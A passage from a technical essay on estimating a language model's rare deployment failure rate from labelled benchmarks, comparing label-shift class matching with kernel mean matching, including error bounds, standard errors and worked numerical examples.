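Dussap and colleagues also state a version with ‖w‖/√n in place of the sum, where n is the total size of the benchmark and w_i is class i's share of deployment divided by its share of the benchmark. They present this version as always at least as tight as the one with min n_i, but that is a slip. In the company's case w is (0.02, 1.98), so ‖w‖/√n is 0.044, while 1/√(min n_i) is 0.032. Both versions are valid, because both follow from the sum, but neither always beats the other. The ‖w‖ version is better when a class is rare in both datasets. If the company had collected 20 failures and 1,980 successes, the ‖w‖ term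 would be 0.032 and the min n_i term 0.224. (The sum itself would be 0.024.)

### Class separation

For two classes, Δmin is ½‖Φ_F − Φ_S‖², half the squared distance between the class averages. We can write the output of the company's detector as (1, 0) for a flag and (0, 1) for no flag, the feature map that reproduces black-box shift estimation. The average is then (0.90, 0.10) for failures and (0.05, 0.95) for successes. The difference is (0.85, −0.85), so Δmin is 0.7225 and √Δmin is 0.85. For any yes-or-no detector that flags failures more often than successes, √Δmin is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

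If a classifier has the same accuracy a on both classes, the averages are (a, 1 − a) and (1 − a, a), so Δmin = (2a − 1)². The paper gives Δmin as 2a − 1, which is actually √Δmin, so putting the printed value into the theorem produces a bound that is too small. At 60% accuracy, Δmin is 0.04 instead of 0.2, and the correct bound is 2.2 times as wide. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's conclusion that, for balanced classes, its separation factor matches the one in the bound of Lipton and colleagues, because the theorem uses √Δmin.

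With more classes, Δmin is close to zero whenever some class looks almost like a mix of the others. The classifier that sorted prompts into jailbreak attempts, tool tasks and ordinary questions has a Δmin of 0.73, because it rarely confuses any of the three. Splitting tool tasks into two kinds that the classifier can't tell apart would bring Δmin to zero, and the theorem would no longer give any bound on the error.

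### The guarantee in the running example

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and R is 2 + √(2 log 80) = 4.96. The bound is then

2 × 4.96 / 0.85 × (0.0316 + 0.001) = 0.381.

If the estimated share of failures is too high by e, the share of successes is too low by e, so ‖α̂ − α*‖ is √2·e. The guaranteed error in the failure rate is therefore 0.381/√2, or about 27 percentage points. When the true rate is 1%, the theorem guarantees only that the company's estimate will fall between 0% and 28%.

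The bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so collecting more data narrows it slowly. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 points, the company would need about 68 million labelled items in each class, even with unlimited deployment transcripts. With one million transcripts, no benchmark would be large enough, because the 1/√m term alone contributes 0.8 points.

Some of this width comes from the proof and not from the problem. The older bound of Iyer and colleagues is, for two classes,

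e² ≤ C² · (5/m + 2/n_F + 2/n_S) · (1 + √log(2/δ))² / ‖Φ_F − Φ_S‖²,

which guarantees an error of at most 15 points in the same example. Dussap and colleagues call their own bound tighter, and as the number of classes grows it is. For c classes, the first term in the older bound is (c² + 1)/m, so its contribution to the error grows roughly in proportion to c, while the corresponding term in Theorem 1 stays at 1/√m. For the labelled data the advantage is smaller than the 2023 paper suggests. It describes the older bound as containing the sum of the 1/√n_i, but the 2014 theorem contains the square root of the sum of the 2/n_i. For classes of equal size, that makes the improvement a factor of about √c, not c.

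With only two classes, this advantage is too small to make up for the factor of 2 that enters Theorem 1 in step 2. That factor is unnecessary. The set of all possible blends is convex, and the estimated blend is the point in it closest to Φ(Q̂). Projecting two points onto a convex set never moves them further apart. The true-proportions blend is already in the set, so its distance from the estimated blend is at most its distance from Φ(Q̂), not twice that distance. Dussap and colleagues use this property of projections in the proof of their next theorem. The 2 inside R can also become a 1, because a random vector of length at most C has variance at most C².

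| Bound, at 95% confidence | Guaranteed error in the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Theorem 1 with ‖w‖/√n | 37 points |
| Theorem 1 with 1/√(min n_i) | 27 points |
| Iyer and colleagues | 15 points |
| Theorem 1 without the factor of 2 | 13 points |
| The same, with 1 + √(2 log(2c/δ)) for R | 11 points |

Other published bounds are no more useful here. Lipton and colleagues' bound for black-box shift estimation requires more than 3,600 labelled benchmark items for this detector. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2026) covers a harder version of the problem, in which the source has labelled examples of only one class plus an unlabelled mixture. Its bound has the same form, a constant divided by the square root of the smallest sample size and by a distance between average features. With samples of 1,000 and a Gaussian kernel, the bound is at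 least 18 points at 95% confidence, even if the averages are as far apart as the kernel allows.

All these bounds must hold for the worst distribution that satisfies their assumptions. Iyer and colleagues warn that theirs "may be overly pessimistic" for a particular dataset. The company's successes are far from the worst case, since the detector gives 95% of them the same verdict. Their feature vectors have a variance of 0.095, whereas the boundedness condition allows up to 1. *Variance-Aware Estimation of Kernel Mean Embedding* (2022) derives error bounds whose main term depends on the actual variance, and shows how to estimate that variance from the data. Using such a bound in step 4 would tighten the guarantee further.

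### The error to expect in practice

A standard error gives the typical size of the error instead of a limit on it. Let f be the detector's false-alarm rate, t its detection rate and p the share of deployment transcripts that it flags. The estimate is α̂ = (p̂ − f̂)/(t̂ − f̂). Since p = (1 − α*)f + α*t, where α* is now the true failure rate,

α̂ − α* = [(p̂ − p) − (1 − α*)(f̂ − f) − α*(t̂ − t)] / (t̂ − f̂).

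The three errors in the brackets come from separate samples, so their variances add. The variance of an observed share is x(1 − x)/N, where x is the true share and N the sample size. For large samples,

(standard error)² ≈ [p(1 − p)/m + (1 − α*)²f(1 − f)/n_S + α*²t(1 − t)/n_F] / (t − f)².

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the same formula. For the company it gives:

| What the company has to estimate | Labelled or unlabelled data | Standard error from this source alone |
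|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 1,000 successes | 0.80 points |
| Share flagged in deployment | 1,000,000 transcripts | 0.03 points |
| Detection rate | 1,000 failures | 0.01 points |

The total is 0.80 points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about false alarms. This is far below 27 points but still almost as large as the failure rate. Successes make up 99% of deployment, so an error in the false-alarm rate carries over almost in full. Among 1,000 successes, the company should expect 50 false alarms, give or take about seven. If it sees 57, it will estimate a failure rate of 0.2%, and if it sees 43, it will estimate 1.8%. About one benchmark in ten would contain 59 or more false alarms, and the company would then report that its model never fails. The confidence interval that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends would typically run from 0% to 2.5%.

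Bringing the false-alarm part of the standard error down to 0.1 points takes about 64,000 labelled successes. Bringing the total down to 0.1 points takes about 71,000, if the other two samples stay the same size. (These figures aren't directly comparable with the 68 million, which was for a 95% guarantee. With unlimited transcripts, an ordinary 95% margin of 0.1 points would take about 250,000 successes.)

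The formula also shows that the company divided its labels badly. The best ratio of successes to failures is (1 − α*)√(f(1 − f)) to α*√(t(1 − t)), or about 72 to 1. With 1,973 successes and 27 failures, the same 2,000 labels would give a standard error of 0.58 points. A company doesn't know α*, f and t in advance, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests choosing the split from a small labelled pilot sample, for example ten items per class.

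A better detector would help more than a better split, and when failures are rare, a better detector is mainly one that flags fewer successes. Suppose a second detector catches only 60% of failures but flags just 0.1% of successes. With the original 1,000 labels per class, its standard error is about 0.17 points, almost five times smaller than the first detector's, though this figure is rough because the company would expect only one false alarm among the 1,000 labelled successes. Yet √Δmin falls from 0.85 to 0.60, so the guarantee from Theorem 1 worsens from 27 points to 38. Ranking the two detectors by this guarantee puts them in the wrong order, because Δmin measures the gap between the classes but not how much the successes vary.

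The same problem affects kernels. For two classes, DFM gives each transcript a score, g(x) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ_F − Φ_S⟩, and compares the average scores of failures, successes and deployment transcripts. The standard error formula still holds after replacing each x(1 − x) with the variance of g in that sample, and t − f with the gap between the classes' average scores. Dussap and colleagues choose the kernel's bandwidth by maximising Δmin. For a rare failure, it would make more sense to choose the bandwidth with the smallest estimated standard error.

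*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/(t − f)², and that with a weak detector the corrected estimate can be less accurate than the raw one. Suppose a cautious detector flags 20% of failures and 0.5% of successes. It would flag 0.70% of the company's transcripts, 0.3 points below the true failure rate. The corrected estimate would be right on average but have a standard error of 1.1 points, so the company would usually do better to report the raw figure, though it couldn't know this from the flagged share alone.

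Rarer failures are harder to estimate. If the true rate were 0.1% instead of 1%, the first detector's standard error would still be 0.8 percentage points, which is eight times the rate itself. To keep the standard error at a tenth of the failure rate, the company would need about 64,000 labelled successes at a rate of 1% and about 6.6 million at a rate of 0.1%. Each tenfold drop in the failure rate multiplies the number of labels needed by about a hundred, unless the detector's false-alarm rate also drops.

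### When the classes are kinds of request

Errors in the class proportions matter less when the classes are kinds of request. To see how much less, let r_i be the true failure rate for requests of kind i, r̂_i its estimate from the benchmark and r̄ the plain average of the r_i. The error in the overall failure rate splits into two parts:

Σα̂_i r̂_i − Σα*_i r_i = Σ(α̂_i − α*_i)(r_i − r̄) + Σα̂_i(r̂_i − r_i).

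Subtracting r̄ in the first part changes nothing, because the errors in the shares add up to zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that an inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths,

error ≤ ‖r − r̄‖ · ‖α̂ − α*‖ + Σα̂_i|r̂_i − r_i|.

The factor ‖r − r̄‖ measures how much the failure rate varies between kinds of request. If every kind failed equally often, it would be zero, and the evaluator wouldn't need to know the shares. With rates of 20%, 2% and 0.5%, it is 0.15. Treating failure as a class amounts to setting the rates to 100% and 0%, which makes the factor 0.71. An error of a given size in the class proportions can therefore shift the estimated failure rate about a fifth as much when the classes are these three kinds of request as when they are failure and success.

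Even so, the worst-case bound is still too wide to use. With 1,000 labelled prompts of each kind, a million deployment prompts and the earlier three-way classifier, Theorem 1 limits ‖α̂ − α*‖ to 0.39 at 95% confidence. Multiplying by 0.15 gives an error bound of about 6 percentage points, not counting any error in the failure rates.

The standard error is more encouraging. Suppose the evaluator also grades the model's replies to a separate 1,000 prompts of each kind. Errors in the shares then contribute about 0.06 percentage points and errors in the failure rates about 0.20, which combine to 0.21 points on a true rate of 0.98%. Most of the error from the failure rates comes from ordinary questions. They make up 80% of deployment, but 1,000 of them contain only about five failures, so the evaluator can't measure their failure rate precisely. Adding more graded ordinary questions to the benchmark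 would reduce the standard error more than improving the classifier would.

The second part of the error also includes any difference between a kind's failure rates on the benchmark and in deployment, and a larger benchmark would not reduce that difference.

### How much a better method could help

Tolstikhin and Sriperumbudur (2016) prove in *Minimax Estimation of Kernel Mean Embeddings* that no method of estimating an average feature vector can make the worst-case error shrink faster than one over the square root of the sample size. This minimax bound holds however smooth the kernel or the data distribution is, so a better way of averaging the features could improve the constant but not the rate.

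For label shift itself, *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem* (Maity, Sun and Banerjee, 2020) finds the best possible convergence rate for training a classifier when the target data have no labels, and shows that black-box shift estimation achieves it. The part of the error that comes from estimating the class proportions shrinks at the usual square-root rate in both the number of labelled items and the number of unlabelled ones. However, the analysis assumes that each class makes up at least some fixed share of both datasets, specifically to avoid the problems of imbalanced classes, so the result doesn't show how the error behaves as failures become rarer.

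Better methods can reduce the constant, and the best possible constant for large samples is known. In *A Semiparametric Efficient Approach To Label Shift Estimation and Quantification*, Chow (2022) proves a lower limit on the large-sample variance for a family of methods that includes black-box shift estimation and maximum likelihood. The analysis is semiparametric, meaning it assumes nothing about the shape of each class's distribution. Chow also constructs a method that reaches the limit by replacing the classifier in the usual correction with a function chosen to minimise the variance. In Chow's experiments, this method improved most on existing ones when unlabelled items far outnumbered labelled ones, as they do for the company.

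Such methods can't help if the company has only a yes-or-no verdict. It then has three measurements (the flagged shares of its failures, its successes and its deployment transcripts) from which to estimate three unknowns (t, f and α*). Maximum likelihood therefore gives the same answer as the simple formula whenever the formula's answer is between 0% and 100%.

With more than one feature, DFM's weights leave some room for improvement. In the earlier example, users complain after 40% of failures and 2% of successes. If complaints and flags are independent among successes, the standard error is 0.80 points with the detector alone and 0.70 with DFM using both features, which puts 83% of the weight on the detector. The optimal weights, which account for how noisy each feature is among successes, would put 67% on the detector and reduce the standard error to 0.66 points, a smaller improvement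 than the one from adding the second feature.

Tian, Zhang and Zhao (2023), in *ELSA*, report larger gains from a method based on similar theory. On images of handwritten digits, with 5,000 labelled and 5,000 unlabelled items, it reduced the mean squared error of the estimated class weights by 44% compared with a regularised form of black-box shift estimation. It was about as accurate as maximum likelihood with a well-calibrated classifier, but didn't need calibration. A 44% reduction is equivalent to having about 1.8 times as much data, but it would lower the company's standard error only from 0.80 points to 0.60.

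Labelling a random sample of deployment transcripts would help much more. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* considers this case, where the failure rate among the labelled items is itself an estimate of the target's failure rate. If the company graded 2,000 random transcripts, it would find about 20 failures, and counting them would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.22 points. If it used the same labels only to measure the detector's error rates, and then corrected the flagged share, the standard error would be 0.58 points. The paper's most efficient estimator combines the count with the detector's verdicts on the other transcripts, but the detector has so many false alarms that the standard error falls only to 0.21 points. The company can't use these methods with its current benchmark, because the benchmark is not a random sample of deployment.

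## The case for weighting each test item

Matching class proportions requires an evaluator to sort the benchmark into classes, and each class has to look the same in deployment. Weighting each benchmark item separately requires neither. It relies on covariate shift instead, so every grade on the benchmark is still valid in deployment, and the only problem is that the benchmark contains some prompts too often and others too rarely. The ideal weight for a prompt x is β(x) = Q(x)/P(x), which is how many times more common the prompt is in deployment than in the benchmark. Weighting by this ratio turns a benchmark average into a deployment average:

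E_P[β(x) r(x)] = E_Q[r(x)],

where r(x) is again the chance of failure given x.

Evaluators don't know β, so they have to estimate it. If they estimate P and Q separately and divide, a small error in P produces a large error in the ratio wherever P is small. Kernel mean matching (KMM), which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2006, finds the weights without estimating P or Q, by making the benchmark's weighted average features match the average features of deployment.

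### Choosing the weights

Let x₁, …, x_n be the benchmark prompts and z₁, …, z_m the deployment prompts. KMM chooses the weights w₁, …, w_n that

minimise ‖(1/n) Σ w_iΦ(x_i) − (1/m) Σ Φ(z_j)‖², subject to 0 ≤ w_i ≤ B and |(1/n) Σ w_i − 1| ≤ ε.

The cap B stops a few items from dominating the result, and the small tolerance ε lets the average weight differ slightly from 1. Expanding the square gives another quadratic program,

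minimise ½wᵀKw − κᵀw, with K_ij = k(x_i, x_j) and κ_i = (n/m) Σ_j k(x_i, z_j),

but this one has a variable for every benchmark item instead of one for every class. The estimated failure rate is (1/n) Σ w_i y_i, where y_i is 1 if the model failed on item i and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the benchmark has 600 prompts, with 200 of each kind of request in the three-request example, and Φ records only the kind of request. Deployment is again 1% jailbreak attempts, 19% tool tasks and 80% ordinary questions.

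| Kind of request | Prompts | Failures | Weight per prompt | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 200 | 40 | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| Tool tasks | 200 | 4 | 0.57 | 2.28 |
| Ordinary questions | 200 | 1 | 2.40 | 2.40 |

The weighted failures add up to 5.88, and 5.88/600 is 0.98%. The program doesn't use the grades, so the same weights work for any model and any grading rule on these prompts.

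With features this crude, weighting each item gives the same estimate as multiplying each kind's failure rate by its share of deployment. Item weights are more useful when the features are finer. Suppose half the benchmark's tool tasks are long calculations, which fail 3.5% of the time, and half are simple lookups, which fail 0.5% of the time. In deployment, 90% of tool tasks are lookups. An evaluator who treats tool tasks as one class applies the benchmark's average of 2% and reports an overall failure rate of 0.98%. If Φ distinguishes long calculations from lookups, KMM gives the lookups more weight without anyone having to define the two classes, and the estimate falls to the correct 0.75%.

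The method suits benchmarks whose designers chose the items by their inputs. It fails on the company's benchmark of 1,000 failures and 1,000 successes, because the company chose those by outcome. The detector flags 47.5% of the benchmark and 5.85% of deployment, so if the company weights its transcripts by the detector's verdict, each flagged transcript gets a weight of 0.12 and each of the others gets 1.79. The weighted benchmark then has the same flag rate as deployment, but the estimated failure rate is 14.5% instead of 1%, because 95% of the flagged transcripts in the benchmark are failures, compared with 15% in deployment. To use item weights this way, the company would have to run its model on prompts that it picked without regard to how the model did on them.

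### Why matching averages limits the error

Suppose r belongs to the kernel's space of functions, so that r(x) = ⟨r, Φ(x)⟩. Then the weighted average of r over the benchmark is the inner product of r with the weighted average feature vector, and

(1/n) Σ w_i r(x_i) − E_Q[r] = ⟨r, (1/n) Σ w_iΦ(x_i) − Φ(Q)⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most ‖r‖ times the MMD that remains after weighting. The individual weights don't have to be correct. If KMM gave one lookup twice its correct weight and a similar lookup none, the estimate would still be close.

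The evaluator sees grades and not r, which adds noise of (1/n) Σ w_i(y_i − r(x_i)). Its size depends on how unequal the weights are. A common measure is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

which is n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single item has all the weight. If the weights average 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the noise, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

|estimated failure rate − true failure rate| ≤ ‖r‖ · MMD + √(log(2/δ) / (2·ESS)).

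*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) proves a bound with the same two parts for a related problem. A closer match usually requires more unequal weights, so reducing the first part tends to increase the second.

For the 600 prompts above, the ESS is 296. With a million deployment prompts, the remaining MMD is at most about 0.001 and ‖r‖ is 0.201, so the first part is negligible. The second part is 7.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. The standard error, which uses the actual failure rates instead of the worst case, is 0.44 points.

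### Three rates of convergence

Yu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, worked out how fast the error shrinks as the samples grow. Their motivating problem was close to this one: ranking several classifiers by their error on new data without labelling any of it. They assume that β(x) never exceeds the cap B, and they split the error into four terms using a stand-in function h from the kernel's space:

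1. (1/n) Σ w_i(y_i − r(x_i)) is the noise in the grades.
2. (1/n) Σ (w_i − β_i)(r(x_i) − h(x_i)) is the cost of replacing r with h.
3. (1/n) Σ (w_i − β_i)h(x_i) is the matching error for h.
4. (1/n) Σ β_i r(x_i) − E_Q[r] is the luck of which prompts ended up in the benchmark.

The first and last terms are each at most B√(log(2/δ)/2n) with high probability. KMM's weights match the deployment sample at least as closely as the true ratios β_i do, because the true ratios satisfy the program's constraints. The third term is therefore at most 2‖h‖ times the mismatch under the true ratios, and that mismatch shrinks in proportion to √(B²/n + 1/m).

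Only the second term depends on how well the kernel suits r. If r itself belongs to the kernel's space, h can be r and the second term disappears. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is then at most

(1 + 2C‖r‖) · √(2(B²/n + 1/m) log(6/δ)),

where C is again the largest possible length of Φ(x). This is the parametric rate, the same square-root rate as for class proportions. For 2,000 prompts split evenly among the three kinds, with B = 2.4 and a million deployment prompts, the bound is 23 points at 95% confidence. That is no more useful than the 27 points for class matching. The standard error would be 0.24 points.

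If r lies outside the space, a closer approximation h needs a larger norm, so reducing the second term increases the third. The best compromise depends on how quickly the approximation error falls as the allowed norm R grows. When it falls like R^(−θ/2), Yu and Szepesvári get an overall error of order n^(−θ/(2(θ+2))) in the benchmark size n, and the same power in m. When it falls only like (log R)^(−s), the overall error shrinks like a power of 1/log n, provided m grows at least as fast as n.

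| How well the kernel suits r | Error shrinks like | Benchmark needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| r is in the kernel's space | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as large |
| r is less smooth, with θ = 2 | n^(−1/4) | 16 times as large |
| Logarithmic case, with s = 1 | 1/log n | from 2,000 prompts to 4 million |

The logarithmic rate can arise with the Gaussian kernel, the most popular choice. Every function in that kernel's space is infinitely smooth, and under mild conditions the middle rate is available only if r is infinitely smooth too, so a failure probability with a kink gets the logarithmic rate at best. These rates are upper bounds on the error, and KMM may do better in practice. Yu and Szepesvári suspected that their middle rate was close to the best possible but left the question open. With KMM, the evaluator doesn't need to know θ to get whichever rate applies.

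The analysis also assumes that the prompts are independent draws, which is doubtful for a benchmark containing fifty variants of one template. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) studies the same estimator without that assumption, but it still assumes the noise in the outcomes is independent given the inputs.

### The norm that nobody can measure

An evaluator can compute the remaining MMD and the ESS from unlabelled prompts, but needs ‖r‖ to convert the MMD into percentage points of failure rate. We could calculate ‖r‖ in the three-request example because r took only three values. For real prompts, Yu and Szepesvári call the assumption that r lies in the kernel's space "impossible to verify" and say that it is almost certainly false in practice. Even if it holds, they note, ‖r‖ generally cannot be computed.

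Many functions fit the grades on a finite set of prompts. The one that varies most gently has the smallest norm, so if the grades are noise-free, its norm is a lower limit on ‖r‖. The grades give no upper limit, because r could have a spike at prompts nobody tested.

Engineers face the same problem in safe Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm tunes a machine by trial and error without crossing a safety limit. The standard algorithms need an upper bound on the norm of an unknown function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls this "a severe limitation", because engineers can't derive such a bound from what they typically know about a machine. In the experiments of *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), too small a bound led to safety violations, and the paper warns that a bound that is far too large can prevent the algorithm from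 exploring at all. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) proposes estimating the norm from data with a statistical guarantee, but its literature review found only one earlier safe optimisation method that could do this. The norm is unlikely to be easier to guess for a language model than for a machine whose physics engineers understand.

There is also a specific reason to expect a large norm. Safety training teaches a model to refuse some requests and answer others, and the boundary between them can be sharp. For any two prompts,

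|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ ‖r‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖,

and with a Gaussian kernel the last factor is √(2 − 2k(x, x′)). Suppose the model gives a harmful answer to one prompt 2% of the time and to a slightly reworded version 90% of the time, and the two prompts lie a tenth of a bandwidth apart. The last factor is then 0.10, so ‖r‖ must be at least 0.88/0.10 = 8.8, over forty times its value in the three-request example. If the prompts were a hundredth of a bandwidth apart, ‖r‖ would be at least 88. If r actually jumps, it isn't in the space at all, since every function in the space is continuous.

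With a norm of 8.8, even a very close match is uninformative. A sample of a million deployment prompts can leave an error of about 0.001 in the average feature vector, which adds 8.8 × 0.001, or 0.9 percentage points, to the error bound. That is almost as large as the failure rate the company wants to measure. A smaller bandwidth would reduce the norm by putting the two prompts further apart relative to σ. But each benchmark prompt would then count as similar only to near-copies of itself, which would make it hard for KMM to match a million varied prompts with 2,000.

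### Overlap and effective sample size

The ratio Q(x)/P(x) is infinite for a request that occurs in deployment but never in the benchmark. Reweighting cannot correct for this, because the benchmark has no such item to weight. Suppose 5% of deployment consists of requests to summarise a long document, which the benchmark lacks, and the three familiar kinds make up the rest in their old proportions. The true failure rate is then 0.93% plus 5% of the failure rate on summaries, so it could be anywhere from 0.93% to 5.93%.

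KMM still returns an estimate. With a feature for each of the four kinds and weights that average exactly 1, the closest match spreads the missing 5% equally over the three familiar kinds. This nearly triples the share of jailbreak attempts, from 0.95% to 2.6%, and gives an estimate of 1.31%. That estimate depends on the geometry of the features and contains no information about summaries. The only warning is the remaining MMD of 0.058, far larger than chance would leave with a million deployment prompts, and even that would disappear with a coarser feature map that placed summaries among ordinary questions.

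Thin coverage causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose the 600-prompt benchmark contained 290 jailbreak attempts, 290 tool tasks and only 20 ordinary questions. Each ordinary question would need a weight of 24, and the ESS would fall from 296 to 31. There is a 90% chance that no ordinary question would produce a failure, and the estimate would then typically be about 0.6%. A single failure among them would raise it to about 4.6%. Capping the weights at 10 would make the estimate steadier, but ordinary questions would then count for at most a third of the total instead of 80%.

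Laghuvarapu and colleagues deal with partial overlap by leaving out some of the deployment data. Their selective version of KMM gives each deployment item z_j a weight a_j between 0 and 1, and chooses these weights together with the benchmark weights so that the weighted benchmark matches the weighted deployment data. A constraint keeps the average a_j above a chosen minimum, because otherwise the optimization could produce a perfect match by discarding everything. The procedure then drops the deployment items with low a_j and runs ordinary KMM on the rest.

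They tested it on predictions about drug molecules, using conformal prediction, a method that gives each molecule a set of possible labels designed to contain the right one at a stated rate, such as 90%. The test set was the 15% of molecules least like the average one, and selective KMM kept half of those. On Tox21, a dataset about toxicity, the average gap between the stated and actual rates was 40.9 percentage points without weights, 5.3 with KMM and 1.5 with selective KMM. Weighting left much larger gaps on a dataset about which molecules reach the brain, where the average was 42.4 points without weights, 31.9 with KMM and 21.3 with selective KMM.

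These improvements apply only to the molecules the method kept. A developer who used it to drop the document summaries would get a sound estimate for the other 95% of traffic, but the overall failure rate would be as uncertain as before. If the failure is rare, dropping even 1% of traffic leaves an uncertainty as large as the failure rate. The developer would have to grade a sample of the dropped conversations, which the selection step helps to find.

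### The plug-in alternative

Covariate shift also permits a simpler method, called a plug-in estimate. An evaluator uses the graded benchmark to fit a function r̂ that predicts failure from the prompt, then averages its predictions over the deployment prompts. Yu and Szepesvári compared error bounds for the two methods and concluded that KMM was superior. In the smoothest cases, KMM's error shrinks like n^(−1/2), whereas their plug-in bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4) and requires the evaluator to know θ in advance.

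In *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, Adil and Błasiok (2025) found that this advantage disappears with a different way of fitting r̂. No input is more than B times as common in deployment as in the benchmark, so if r̂ is wrong by e/B on average over the benchmark, it is wrong by at most e on average in deployment. Fitting r̂ that closely takes about (‖r‖B/e)² benchmark items, and averaging it takes about (‖r‖/e)² deployment items. The standard analysis of KMM gives the same two numbers. KMM often does better in experiments, but Adil and Błasiok argue that existing theory doesn't explain why. Their comparison assumes that each label gives r(x) exactly. A grade on a single reply shows only whether the model failed that time, so the result doesn't transfer directly to failure rates.

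Another result suggests that the two methods are closely related. *Augmented balancing weights as linear regression* (2023) considers a version of kernel matching that penalises the squared size of the weights instead of capping them and forbidding negative ones. This version gives an estimate numerically identical to the plug-in estimate from kernel ridge regression, which fits r̂ by least squares with a penalty on its norm. So any difference between KMM and that plug-in method must come from how KMM restricts the weights.

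An evaluator can also combine the two by averaging r̂ over deployment and then using the weighted benchmark to correct its mistakes:

(1/m) Σ r̂(z_j) + (1/n) Σ w_i(y_i − r̂(x_i)).

If r̂ comes from separate data, the matching error is at most ‖r − r̂‖, rather than ‖r‖, times the MMD between the weighted benchmark and the deployment sample. A good r̂ can therefore compensate for an imperfect match. *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (2019) uses regression in this way to stabilize KMM, because unstable weights sometimes made KMM less accurate than regression alone. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) develop a combined estimator for cases where past decisions also determined which outcomes were recorded. On intensive-care records, the estimator tracked a model's true error more closely than plug-in methods did. It still requires Q(x)/P(x) to be bounded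 and covariate shift to hold, and they note that the data can't directly test the second assumption.

Adil and Błasiok also prove a guarantee without the assumption about ‖r‖. It holds for every bounded r, provided the logarithm of the density ratio is a function in the kernel's space. The number of samples needed for an error of e grows as 1/e⁸, so halving the error takes 256 times as much data.

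### Item weights in practice

The best-known system that uses item weights to evaluate models is *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021). Chen, Goel and colleagues argued that weighting fails on raw features because there are too many of them and because some change without affecting the model's accuracy. For example, if every deployment prompt carried a date stamp and no benchmark prompt did, the two sets would not overlap, even if the date made no difference to the replies. Users of Mandoline therefore write slices, which are yes-or-no functions such as "the image is blurry" or "the sentence contains a negation". Mandoline computes weights from the slices alone, using a method other than KMM that can also allow for mistakes in the slices.

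They tested it on tasks where they knew the true accuracy. They raised the share of blurry images among photographs of faces from 1% to 30%, and changed how often online comments mentioned particular groups. They also used the SNLI dataset to predict how accurately eight language models would judge whether one sentence follows from another on MNLI, a more varied dataset. The table gives the average error of the accuracy estimate in percentage points.

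| Task | No weights | KMM on raw features | Classifier-based weights on raw features | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (smaller of two models) | 1.96 | 1.97 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Online comments | 1.62 | 1.25 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sentence pairs, three labels | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| Sentence pairs, two labels | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

KMM on raw features did little better than using no weights, and it did slightly worse on two of the four tasks. Mandoline's error on the faces would be tolerable when estimating a failure rate of 1%, but in that task a single slice captured the entire shift and the users knew which one. On the sentence pairs, where the slices were guesses, the error was larger than the failure rate in the running example. In a harder test on sentence pairs, the error fell from 16.9 points with one slice to 5.9 after Chen and colleagues added three more groups of slices.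 For a language model, the natural slices are kinds of request, as in the 600-prompt example.

Whether weighting helps also depends on how the benchmark's designers chose its items. In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) took 1,620 sound recordings, chose subsets to label in five different ways, and tried to recover the accuracy on the full set with three weighting methods (none of them KMM). Weighting helped when they had picked recordings for variety, although the best method depended on how they had picked them. All three methods failed when they had picked the recordings that the classifier was least sure about, because a small subset of that kind contains almost no easy recordings to give more weight to. Developers who fill a safety benchmark with the prompts that were hardest for their last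 model should expect the same problem.

The closest application to current language models predicts scores on programming benchmarks. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used four CodeLlama models, released between August 2023 and January 2024, and nine benchmarks. They pooled the benchmarks into two sets, of 1,140 and 992 prompts, and used each set to predict the models' average score on the other. Instead of using KMM, they trained two neural networks to estimate how probable each prompt was under each set, weighted each prompt by the ratio of the two probabilities, and cut off the largest tenth of the weights.

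The average error of 1.1 percentage points is less impressive than it sounds. The score was CodeBLEU, which measures how closely generated code resembles a reference solution, not whether it works. For the share of programs that passed their tests, Shi and colleagues report results for only the smallest model, with errors of 2.2 and 2.1 points. A plug-in estimate from ordinary linear regression had an average CodeBLEU error of 1.7 points, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on the weighting. Shi and colleagues also compared five cut-offs for the weights on the same two sets and adopted the most accurate; the other four had average errors of 2.2 to 2.8 points. With only 100 prompts in each set, individual errors reached 17 points.

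Both sets consist of self-contained programming exercises that people wrote to test models. Shi and colleagues did not try to predict performance on requests from real users. They leave for future work the problem of prompts from very different settings, where the two sets would barely overlap.

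## What happens when more than the class proportions change

All the estimates and error bounds for class matching rely on label shift: failures in deployment look like the benchmark's failures, and successes look like the benchmark's successes. When failures are rare, a small departure from this assumption can ruin the estimate. Suppose the company's detector flags 6% of successes in deployment, not the 5% it flags on the benchmark. With a true failure rate of 1%, it then flags 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 6% = 6.84% of transcripts, and the formula gives

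α̂ = (0.0684 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 2.2%.

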